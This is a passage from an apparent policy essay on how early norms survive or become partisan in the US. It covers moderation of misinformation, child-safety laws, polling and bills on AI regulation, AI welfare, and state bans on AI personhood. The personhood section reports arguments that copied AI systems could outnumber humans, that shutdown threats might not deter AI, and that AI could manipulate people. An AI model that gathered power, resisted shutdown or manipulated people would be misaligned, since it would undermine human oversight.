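|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
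| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

People who were told that the headlines were false still rated about a fifth of them as accurate. But the difference between the parties was much the same among those who accepted that a headline was false. Democrats showed some favoritism, with 75% wanting to remove headlines that suited Republicans and 64% wanting to remove those that suited Democrats. Republicans were equally likely to want a headline removed whichever party it helped.

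Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, found that respondents were divided by party over all four kinds of post tested: denial of election results, vaccine safety, the Holocaust and climate change. Most of the 2,564 respondents still preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech, and the poster's party made little difference.

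Appel and colleagues can't tell whether the disagreement over removal comes from deep values or from party leaders. They cite an older study in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans, which supports the party-leader explanation. They also suggest that Republicans may have turned against removal because they thought it targeted them. Their survey took place about six months after Trump's suspension, so it can't show whether people already had these preferences or formed them in response to enforcement.

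Pew's polls only partly support the idea of a Republican backlash. Between 2018 and 2021, Republican support for government restrictions fell by about 10 points, but Democratic support rose by much more. Democrats' alarm about misinformation seems to have widened the gap more than Republicans' resentment did. But Pew asked about government restrictions, and most of the enforcement that angered Republicans came from companies.

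### Rules that both parties still support

The parties fought over misinformation but still agreed about sexual images of children. Federal law requires companies to report this material when they find it, and the largest platforms search for known images automatically. In November 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, were trying to let more victims sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped their abusers. Senators had added the measure to a draft of the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

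The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made fakes. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led it in the Senate, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. The House passed it 409 to 2. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* lists Meta, Google, TikTok and X among its supporters.

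The act makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them and any known copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule took effect in May 2026, and the FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The agency has since warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

Broader bills on children's safety have faced more opposition. In March 2026 the Senate passed a children's privacy bill without objection. The same day a House committee approved the KIDS Act, a package of rules for social media, games and chatbots, 28 to 24 along party lines, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In June the committee's leaders made a deal that added privacy protections and allowed states to set stricter rules. The House then passed the bill 267 to 117, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 588*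 (2026).

By then the main dispute was between the two chambers. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explains that a Senate bill with 76 co-sponsors would give platforms a "duty of care" to prevent harms to minors, including depression, eating disorders and compulsive use. The House bill has no such duty and covers fewer harms, such as sexual exploitation, threats and drugs. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the Senate bill. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), they called the House version "a pale imitation" of accountability for technology companies.

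Opponents of the duty of care fear that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid lawsuits. In October 2026, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the Senate bill. Charles (2026) reported this for the conservative site Townhall in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*, using "censorship", the word Republicans had applied to misinformation rules. But the bill has a Republican sponsor and a long list of supporters, which suggests that the label hasn't yet turned the party against it.

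### What the surviving rules have in common

Timing doesn't explain which rules kept support in both parties. Companies and advocates were already writing norms for moderation in 2018, when Pew found a gap of only 3 points between the parties on false information, yet the parties later split. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, after years of partisan conflict over moderation. The act was arguably still an early norm on its own subject, because the parties had never divided over intimate images. But that doesn't explain why they hadn't, after so many years of arguing about what platforms should remove.

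The most likely reason is that these rules don't put either party at a disadvantage. Neither wants to defend people who publish stolen nude photographs, and removing the photographs doesn't weaken either party's case to voters. But when moderators remove false claims about vaccines or voting, they are often removing claims that politicians have made themselves. Pew's 2025 survey fits this explanation. Supporters of the two parties were 26 points apart on whether companies should restrict false information, but only 14 points apart on extremely violent content, which is less closely tied to what politicians say.

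It also helps that the violation is fairly easy to establish. Consent to the publication of a photograph can be hard to prove, but it doesn't depend on the state of the science or on which experts a company trusts. A victim starts the process by asking a company to remove a particular image, so the company doesn't have to decide which subjects to police. The duty of care is much vaguer, because a company would have to judge which posts contribute to depression, and it could end up removing lawful discussion of religion, sexuality or politics.

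These are also easy cases for agreement, like human cloning, so we can learn little from their success about how to protect a harder norm. The Take It Down Act could still become partisan if officials enforced it unevenly. Trump joked to Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned K-12 Dive about giving ambiguous rules to a "partisan FTC," after Trump fired two of the agency's Democratic commissioners. If the FTC pursued only platforms the president disliked, Democrats would have a reason to oppose a law that nearly all of them voted for.

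## AI safety rules in the United States

By late 2026, AI had begun to divide American politicians, although most voters in both parties still wanted more regulation of it. State legislatures offer the best record of how the division started. They passed a few laws regulating AI between 2019 and 2022, before either party had a clear position on it. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators near the end of that period and followed four of the laws through their hearings and votes.

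### What legislators wanted before ChatGPT

In December 2021 the researchers emailed all 7,355 state legislators. The 129 who took part came from 44 states, and 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Democrats and Republicans didn't differ significantly on that question. Nearly all (96%) supported careful management of AI, but a legislator can agree with that without committing to any particular rule.

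The parties were further apart on what kind of regulation they wanted, and on some uses of AI.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Risks of self-driving cars outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
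| Risks of police use of AI outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

Most Republican legislators surveyed preferred something less strict than formal regulation. Of these Republicans, 53% wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without binding rules, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's own expertise in AI. Only 45% of all the legislators surveyed supported even a fairly mild law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

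The survey's response rate was under 2%, and legislators who answer an email about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. About 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so the margin of error for a gap between the parties is roughly 17 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is therefore probably real, but the survey could easily have missed a moderate gap on whether to start regulating immediately.

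### Four state laws

Some courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2019 Representative Chaney, an Idaho Republican, sponsored a bill to regulate these tools. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped write the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to make the software harder for courts to use.

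The first version of Idaho's bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and supporters warned that it could discriminate by race. One legislator replied that the tools didn't consider race or nationality. A representative of the state's criminal defense lawyers argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice and that the danger from algorithms was only theoretical. Supporters then focused more on secrecy, saying that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The bill narrowly passed its committee, and Chaney agreed to amend it. The final law dropped the bias requirement and gave the public access to the documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets. The heavily Republican legislature passed it unanimously.

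In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. The bill had support from both parties, and representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered in favor. Two years later legislators amended the law to make employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied only on AI to decide who got an in-person interview. The amendment included no way to enforce this, and one Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water." The amendment passed, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

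In 2021 Colorado passed a bill requiring insurers to test their own systems for unfair discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines.

The next year Colorado paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set temporary rules for its use. The law was tougher than the insurance bill but won more Republican votes, including some from legislators who had spoken against that bill. Six academics testified or wrote in support. The association of police chiefs also wanted a pause until there were clear rules. The only opposing witnesses came from a security industry group and from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software and had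 little lobbying experience.

### What turned a bill partisan

Jacobson and colleagues describe four "partisan triggers" that can divide the parties. One is how the problem is defined. Both parties were willing to act on secrecy and privacy, but arguments about racial bias revived an older dispute. Another is the kind of rule, because Republicans accepted a duty to inform people more readily than a duty to report to the state. A third is who takes part. Insurers and civil rights groups had been on opposite sides for years, but legislators of both parties said they would listen to academics about the social effects of AI.

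The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem a bill falls under, meaning the committees, agencies and interest groups that usually handle a subject. A new technology could belong to several subsystems, so a bill's sponsors can choose among them, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping." If a Colorado bill on facial recognition had covered only the police, it would have belonged to criminal justice, where the parties have fought for decades. It also covered schools, which made it partly an education bill. During debate on a bail bill in Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms that the state had used in Medicaid decisions. The example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, which became less about bail and more about how government uses AI.

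Critics of nuclear power did something similar when they took their complaints to an environmental committee. But they were moving an existing issue to a more sympathetic committee, whereas in 2019 nobody had yet settled what kind of issue AI was.

The idea of pseudo-consensus is based mainly on Illinois. Democrats could accept the 2019 notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans could rule out going further. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that telling applicants about AI might do nothing about discrimination and still give employers cover for using it. Legislators could vote yes whether or not they wanted more regulation, so the vote didn't show how the parties would react to the next bill.

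The bail companies don't fit the usual picture of business resisting regulation. An established industry that fears a new technology can persuade Republicans to regulate it, and Jacobson and colleagues see this as a chance for the parties to work together. But ranchers had the same motive when Republican states banned cultivated meat, and those bans divided politicians by party.

Four laws are too few to show which trigger matters most. The Illinois amendment added both race and reporting to the state, so either could have reduced Republican support. Colorado's two bills differed in subject, witnesses and the industry they affected. The facial recognition law also fits poorly with the idea that softer rules attract more Republicans.

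Looking only at regulations that passed probably makes AI policy seem more bipartisan than it was. Legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills in these years, and the researchers found 19 that became law. Most of those laws set up study groups or encouraged the technology.

Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for agreement has narrowed since 2022. AI companies now coordinate their lobbying more, and the risks feel more concrete, so legislators have less reason to defer to academics. If they are right, advocates of early norms could get both parties to agree more easily when the problem was vaguer and the rule lighter. But that kind of agreement gives the parties little practice in accepting rules that would constrain a company.

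### The federal norms of 2023

The Biden administration set the first federal norms on AI safety in 2023. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the government set up an AI Safety Institute. Congress had passed none of this into law, so a new president could undo it without Congress. President Trump revoked the order after returning to office in January 2025.

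The institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At an international AI summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk not about AI safety, the theme of an earlier conference, but about "AI opportunity." Officials were starting to treat the word "safety" as a partisan marker, but voters were not. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in September, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

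An order from one president can last if enough people come to depend on it, as farmers and seed companies did on Reagan's 1986 framework for biotechnology. Biden's order had less than two years to gain such defenders. Its Democratic origins may also have hurt it, if the commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* was right about how Republicans reacted.

Voluntary commitments remained a way of governing AI after the order ended. By early October 2026, Trump had announced that several major AI developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements specified no consequences for breaking them, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Trump had written the month before that AI needed only a "strong and smart"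 president as a guardrail.

A Democratic president and then a Republican one asked AI companies for promises about safety. Their approaches share only the expectation that companies will make such promises and a government office whose name and purpose changed. Companies could drop a promise that carries no penalties about as easily as Meta dropped its fact-checkers.

### Voters in late 2026

In polls from September and October 2026, majorities of both parties wanted more AI regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found support among 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents. A Reuters/Ipsos poll described by 商傳媒 also found 61% support among Republicans, and 80% among Democrats.

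Democrats and Republicans differ more in how worried they are about AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks "very serious." *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between a news agency and a research center.

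| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Want more regulation | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Want stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
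| Limit construction of data centers | Reuters/Ipsos | 69% | 43% | 26 points |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI* | 86% | 18% | 68 points |

These polls used different questions and samples, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, it is fairly clear that people in both parties largely agree on what the government should do in general, and disagree when a question mentions something the parties already fight about. Data centers raise environmental concerns because they use a lot of electricity, and the last question names the president.

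Republicans and Democrats also differ over competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competing with countries such as China, and Democrats to stress limiting environmental harm. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone.

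Republicans also disagree with each other when asked to choose between safety and beating China. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports that Trump voters who identified with his "Make America Great Again" movement split evenly, with 42% on each side, while 54% of his other voters preferred safe and well-regulated AI even if China moved faster. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a later Politico survey in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were divided on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind.

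The wording of a poll question about AI regulation is especially important. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The question mentioned slower development but not a rival country. Politicians who oppose a safety rule will bring up the rival, and support is likely to shrink once people hear that argument.

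### Whether voters have learned the party line

Republican voters' agreement with Democrats could also be temporary. Lenz found that many people adopt their party's position once they learn what it is, and in *Trump and AI* a large share of Republicans didn't seem to have learned it. Among Republicans, 40% approved of Trump's handling of AI, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure, while 77% approved of him as president. Among Democrats, only 10% weren't sure about his handling of AI, and 4% approved.

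Democrats reacted to Trump's position faster than Republicans did. Climate opinion shifted in a similar way when Republicans turned against a position closely associated with Democratic leaders. If Democrats come to see AI regulation as a way to oppose Trump, Republicans could eventually find it less attractive.

So far there is no sign that Trump has turned the country as a whole against AI regulation. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes his approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and reports that he attacked AI "doomers" online in September. Yet Navigator Research's surveys found that support for more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Support could have risen among Democrats while falling among Republicans, but 61% of Republicans are still in favor, so any fall can't have been very large.

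Neither party has a consistent lead in polls on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Rothschild reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which Republicans led on AI by 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error. It was the only issue in the poll on which they were ahead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported "a significant advantage" for Democrats.

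The polls disagree partly because they offer different answers. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party or both equally, and more than half did. When people have to choose a party, many probably choose the one they normally prefer.

Jochim's study of Congress suggests that an issue nobody owns is the kind that attention makes more partisan. Taking a lead of 2 points, as in the AP-NORC and Siena polls, her estimate works out as follows:

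*0.41 − 0.03 × 2 = 0.35*

Each extra point of public attention would then widen the difference between the parties' votes in Congress by about a third of a point. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, according to Navigator Research. Jochim measured attention by asking for the single most important problem, so the two numbers can't be multiplied. Still, the rise in attention suggests that AI is less likely to stay out of party politics.

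However, a party that campaigned openly against AI regulation would have to oppose the views of most of its own supporters. The same was true of genetically modified food, and neither party took a side on that issue. Prominent figures on the left and right are also calling for federal action on AI, including Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right ally of Trump. The president is the exception, and voters are more likely to hear a president's position than any other party cue.

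The parties may divide over AI's effect on jobs before they divide over safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters said AI threatened American workers, compared with 74% for foreign labor competition and 60% for illegal immigration. Leicht expects worry about jobs to shape the politics of AI, and the parties have long favored very different remedies for unemployment.

### AI as a moral issue

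Some opposition to AI has little to do with party. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked whether people oppose AI because of what they expect it to do or because they feel it is wrong. Most participants in their two studies didn't oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still object if it turned out to be beneficial.

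The researchers asked about using AI for art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. These uses raise quite different practical worries, but people who objected to one tended to object to the others. A single underlying attitude, moral opposition, explained the answers best. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people whose moral opposition was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. In some cases the researchers had measured the attitude up to 573 days before the behavior.

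An analysis of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 found that AI attracted moral language at levels comparable to genetically modified organisms and vaccines, though it ranked above both. The sharpest increase came soon after the release of ChatGPT (summary reproduced in Society Speaks, *A moralização da inteligência artificial*, 2026).

The evidence has weak points. People are poor judges of whether they would change their minds, and those who say no benefit could persuade them may only be expressing strong dislike. People who refuse to use AI also have little chance to discover that it is useful, so their refusal could help sustain their attitude as well as result from it.

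Distrust of genetically modified food didn't divide the parties, and school vaccine requirements became partisan only after the pandemic began. Moral feeling evidently doesn't make an issue partisan by itself. But it can make a dispute harder to settle once the parties have taken sides, because people who think something is wrong are less willing to bargain over it.

Moral opposition to AI is also an unreliable source of support for safety rules. A person who thinks AI art is wrong may want less AI altogether and not care how a company tests its most powerful model. Advocates who recruit such people gain supporters, but those supporters may see accepting a technical standard as giving in.

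### Bills in the states and in Congress

The strongest rules on advanced AI so far come from three states where Democrats control both the legislature and the governor's office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers describes both laws in *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

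Most of this is fairly lenient compared with the earlier state laws. Publishing a plan and reporting an accident are forms of transparency, the one goal Idaho's legislators agreed on. Audits go further, but they are also among the principles that companies accepted voluntarily at Trump's request. Illinois and the White House therefore disagree less about what a careful company should do than about whether a government should be able to punish a company that doesn't do it. Democratic and Republican legislators had the same disagreement in the 2021 survey when they were asked about formal regulation.

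The state laws are too new to show whether they can survive a hostile government. The most likely threat to them is federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state law. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which protected the states' right to act. The vote didn't commit any of them to a federal rule, and a senator could have supported it out of respect for state governments without wanting AI regulation anywhere.

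By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law regulating advanced AI, though members had put forward three major proposals. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's comparison, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
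| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harms |

Only one Republican backed any of the three proposals, although about 6 in 10 Republican voters want more regulation. The reverse is true of nuclear power, where members of Congress now agree more than their voters do. Democrats also sponsored all the recombinant DNA bills of 1977 and 1978, but they controlled Congress then and could expect their bills to advance. In 2026 Republicans held both chambers, and few of them had backed a serious alternative.

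The content of the proposals may also put Republicans off. A power to block a company's product is among the most formal kinds of regulation, which Jacobson and colleagues found Republican legislators least willing to support. A bill that only required companies to disclose their tests would probably attract more of them, but it could produce another pseudo-consensus.

Money from outside the parties adds to the pressure. Super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums, were active in the 2026 midterm campaign on behalf of both groups that favor faster AI development and groups that favor regulation. They can support candidates of either party, but their spending rewards candidates for taking a definite position on AI and makes the issue harder to ignore for politicians who might have left it to specialists.

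The 2016 compromise on labels for genetically modified food suggests one way to reach a deal on AI rules. AI companies now face one reporting deadline in California and another in New York, so they have the same reason food companies had to want a single national standard. The offer to override state laws brought food companies into negotiations, but none of the three AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. Adding that provision could win support from companies and some Republicans, but Democrats would have to give up the only binding rules they have managed to pass.

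## Norms on the welfare of AI systems

By late 2026 politicians were campaigning on AI, but very few were asking what people might owe to AI systems themselves. The answer depends largely on whether any of these systems is conscious, meaning it has experiences of its own. People have a reason to treat a system well if it can suffer, but they can't harm one that only produces text about suffering. Researchers can't reliably tell the two apart, partly because AI systems learn from human writing and could describe feelings convincingly without having any.

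### What companies have adopted

In 2024 the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and several colleagues published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which argued that some AI systems might realistically become conscious in the near future. They recommended that AI companies acknowledge that the issue is important and difficult, start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating those systems with appropriate concern. A company could do all three without concluding that any system has interests.

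Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest. It announced a research program on model welfare in April 2025, and that August it gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November 2025 it promised to preserve every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain," according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). In April 2026 its researchers reported that emotion-like structures inside a model affect its behavior, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

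Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, rejects this approach. In an August 2025 essay, *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*, he called work on model welfare premature and dangerous, and wanted companies to avoid building systems that seem conscious. He also feared that a fight over AI rights would add a new division to an already polarized society. OpenAI took a more neutral position, instructing its models in its published 2025 guidelines not to make confident claims either way about their own consciousness.

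The industry therefore has no shared norm on AI welfare. Anthropic's measures also place little burden on the company, since storing an old model is inexpensive and few users are abusive enough for a model to end the conversation. They are company policies, like Meta's fact-checking program, so a new chief executive could quickly drop them.

### Experts who want to go slowly

Between February and April 2026, researchers interviewed 29 experts about how society should govern digital minds. The experts generally described AI welfare as an issue with very low salience that neither the left nor the right had claimed. If that description is accurate, AI welfare is still at the stage when people should act, according to the window hypothesis.

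Saad and others want to act before the issue becomes politicized, but almost all of these experts opposed legislation for now. A few had mixed views and one supported it. The experts preferred to build institutions quietly and gradually, and many thought public advocacy could backfire. All 25 who discussed international coordination among experts favored it.

The experts noted that several groups are already hostile to AI, including parents worried about chatbots and environmentalists opposed to data centers. Many of these critics suspect that talk of conscious AI is industry hype. Some experts also expected many more people to start believing that AI systems are conscious, which could lead to better protections but could also help companies, or the systems themselves, manipulate people.

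The interviewers chose people whose work was relevant to the subject, so the results are better evidence of what specialists want than of what politicians will do. The interviewers asked 27 of the experts about state bills to ban AI personhood. All of them raised concerns, although many thought the bills would have little effect.

### State bans on AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, including humans and corporations. Corporations, for example, can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Since 2022, twelve states have had bills that would deny this status to AI systems, and four of them have passed laws, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander of their study of the bills.

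The early bills had little to do with AI. Idaho's 2022 law denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects," mainly in reaction to activists who wanted legal rights for rivers and other parts of nature. According to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023), North Dakota followed in 2023 out of fear that digital systems would replace human government. Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri later copied definitions from Utah's 2024 law. Washington's bill came three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights, and its Republican sponsor described it as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda."

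Since 2025 the bills have focused on AI. The table draws on legislative records from FastDemocracy and PolicyRisk's *HB 3546*, and on the official analysis of Ohio's bill, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025).

| State | Sponsor | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Tammy Nichols, Republican | No personhood for AI, animals, nature or objects | In force since July 2022 |
| Utah | Representative Brooks, Republican | No government body may grant or recognize personhood for AI, animals, plants, weather and more | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
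| Tennessee | Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, Republicans | "Person" in state law does not include AI, software or machines | Passed 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Cody Maynard, Republican | No personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | Thaddeus Claggett, Republican | AI is nonsentient and cannot be a person, marry, own property or bear liability | In a House committee in April 2026 |
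| Kentucky | Adrielle Camuel, Democrat | AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Sponsor announced it in September 2026 |

Republicans have sponsored most of these bills, but many Democrats have voted for them. Republicans held 75 of the 99 seats in Tennessee's House, so at least 18 Democrats supported the ban there. At least a dozen must have done so in Oklahoma's House. Tennessee's Senate had 27 Republicans and 6 Democrats and voted 26 to 6, so it may have divided by party, but the totals can't confirm this. Camuel's proposal, reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026), suggests that Democrats also see something to gain from the idea.

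Oklahoma's ban failed even though almost no one in the House voted against it. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state had passed almost no AI rules that year, after Trump ordered states not to stifle the technology. Maynard planned to bring some of his ideas back.

### The case for a ban

Supporters' most practical argument is about liability. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, warns that a company could set up an AI system as a separate legal person, have it make decisions too risky for the company itself, and let it fail if something went wrong. Anyone it harmed could sue the AI, which might have no money. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), Claggett wants to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defense.

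Brakel writes for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its model bill for the states, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would apply ordinary product liability law to the most powerful AI models. Developers would be responsible for defects much as carmakers are. They couldn't escape liability by arguing that a model had acted on its own, or use contracts to shift it onto smaller companies that build on their models.

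Another argument is that granting AI systems personhood could weaken human control. A company can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight, so giving each copy a vote or a right to free speech could leave humans outnumbered. Fines and the threat of being switched off might not deter an AI system the way fines and prison deter people. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that even limited rights could lead step by step to humans losing power. They note that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run entirely. They also doubt that current systems are conscious, and argue that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind to justify personhood.

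Many sponsors also want to protect human dignity. Nichols told Kalantry that natural rights are "rooted in human dignity and the Creator" (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, 2025). Claggett appeals to the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett argues that Americans traditionally derived rights from human nature, so a right to free speech belonged to beings who speak by nature. Ehrett expects AI personhood to harden attitudes toward people with disabilities and to make relationships with AI more acceptable, which would lead even fewer people to form families.

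Pody, one of Tennessee's sponsors, makes much the same argument about timing as advocates of early norms. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), he urges the state to draw the line "while AI is still in its infancy."

### The case for keeping options open

Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, agree that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons, but they object to deciding the question now for every future system. Some scholars think advanced AI agents should be able to own property and sign contracts, because courts could then punish them by taking their money or cutting off their computing power. An agent with goals of its own might obey the law to avoid these penalties, even if it felt nothing.

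Alexander and Caviola accept that legal rights could also help a dangerous system gather wealth and power, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. They prefer narrow laws against particular risks, such as AI systems voting or marrying, while public committees study the rest and perhaps test limited forms of legal status on a small scale.

Their argument is weaker on liability, because an AI person that couldn't pay for the damage it caused would be little use to a victim. But a state can make developers liable without permanently banning AI personhood. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers liable mainly through its product liability rules.

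The case for waiting is much stronger when a bill declares AI systems unconscious, because legislators can decide who counts as a person under the law but not whether a machine has feelings. Rost proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major new scientific assessment trigger a review. Britain has a standing committee that advises the government on animal sentience as the science develops.

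Rost also worries that a declaration could discourage research without forbidding it. In 1996 Congress barred the CDC from using its money to promote gun control. The measure, known as the Dickey Amendment, didn't prohibit studies of gun violence, but funding for them fell by 96%. The parallel is loose because the AI bills don't address research budgets.

### Early norms of the opposite kind

The bans are also early norms, and unlike any norm protecting AI systems, they have the force of law. Most people who wanted to act early to protect AI systems have decided to wait, while people who want to rule out AI rights have gone ahead. In their summary, Smith and colleagues found virtually no organized opposition to the bills.

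So far, the bans have been an easy test of whether early norms last. No AI system had legal rights to lose, and hardly any company wanted to grant them, so legislators risked little by voting for a ban. The test will get harder if businesses find that AI-run companies are profitable. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, a right-wing free-marketeer, has already proposed "non-human corporations." Similar proposals in the United States could divide Republicans who favor business from those who object on religious grounds.

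The laws also settle less than either side tends to suggest. All four deny AI systems a legal status, but none declares that AI can't be conscious. The bills that do, such as those in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, haven't passed. Tennessee's bill originally defined "life" and "natural person" too, but LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate replaced those definitions with a single sentence about machines.

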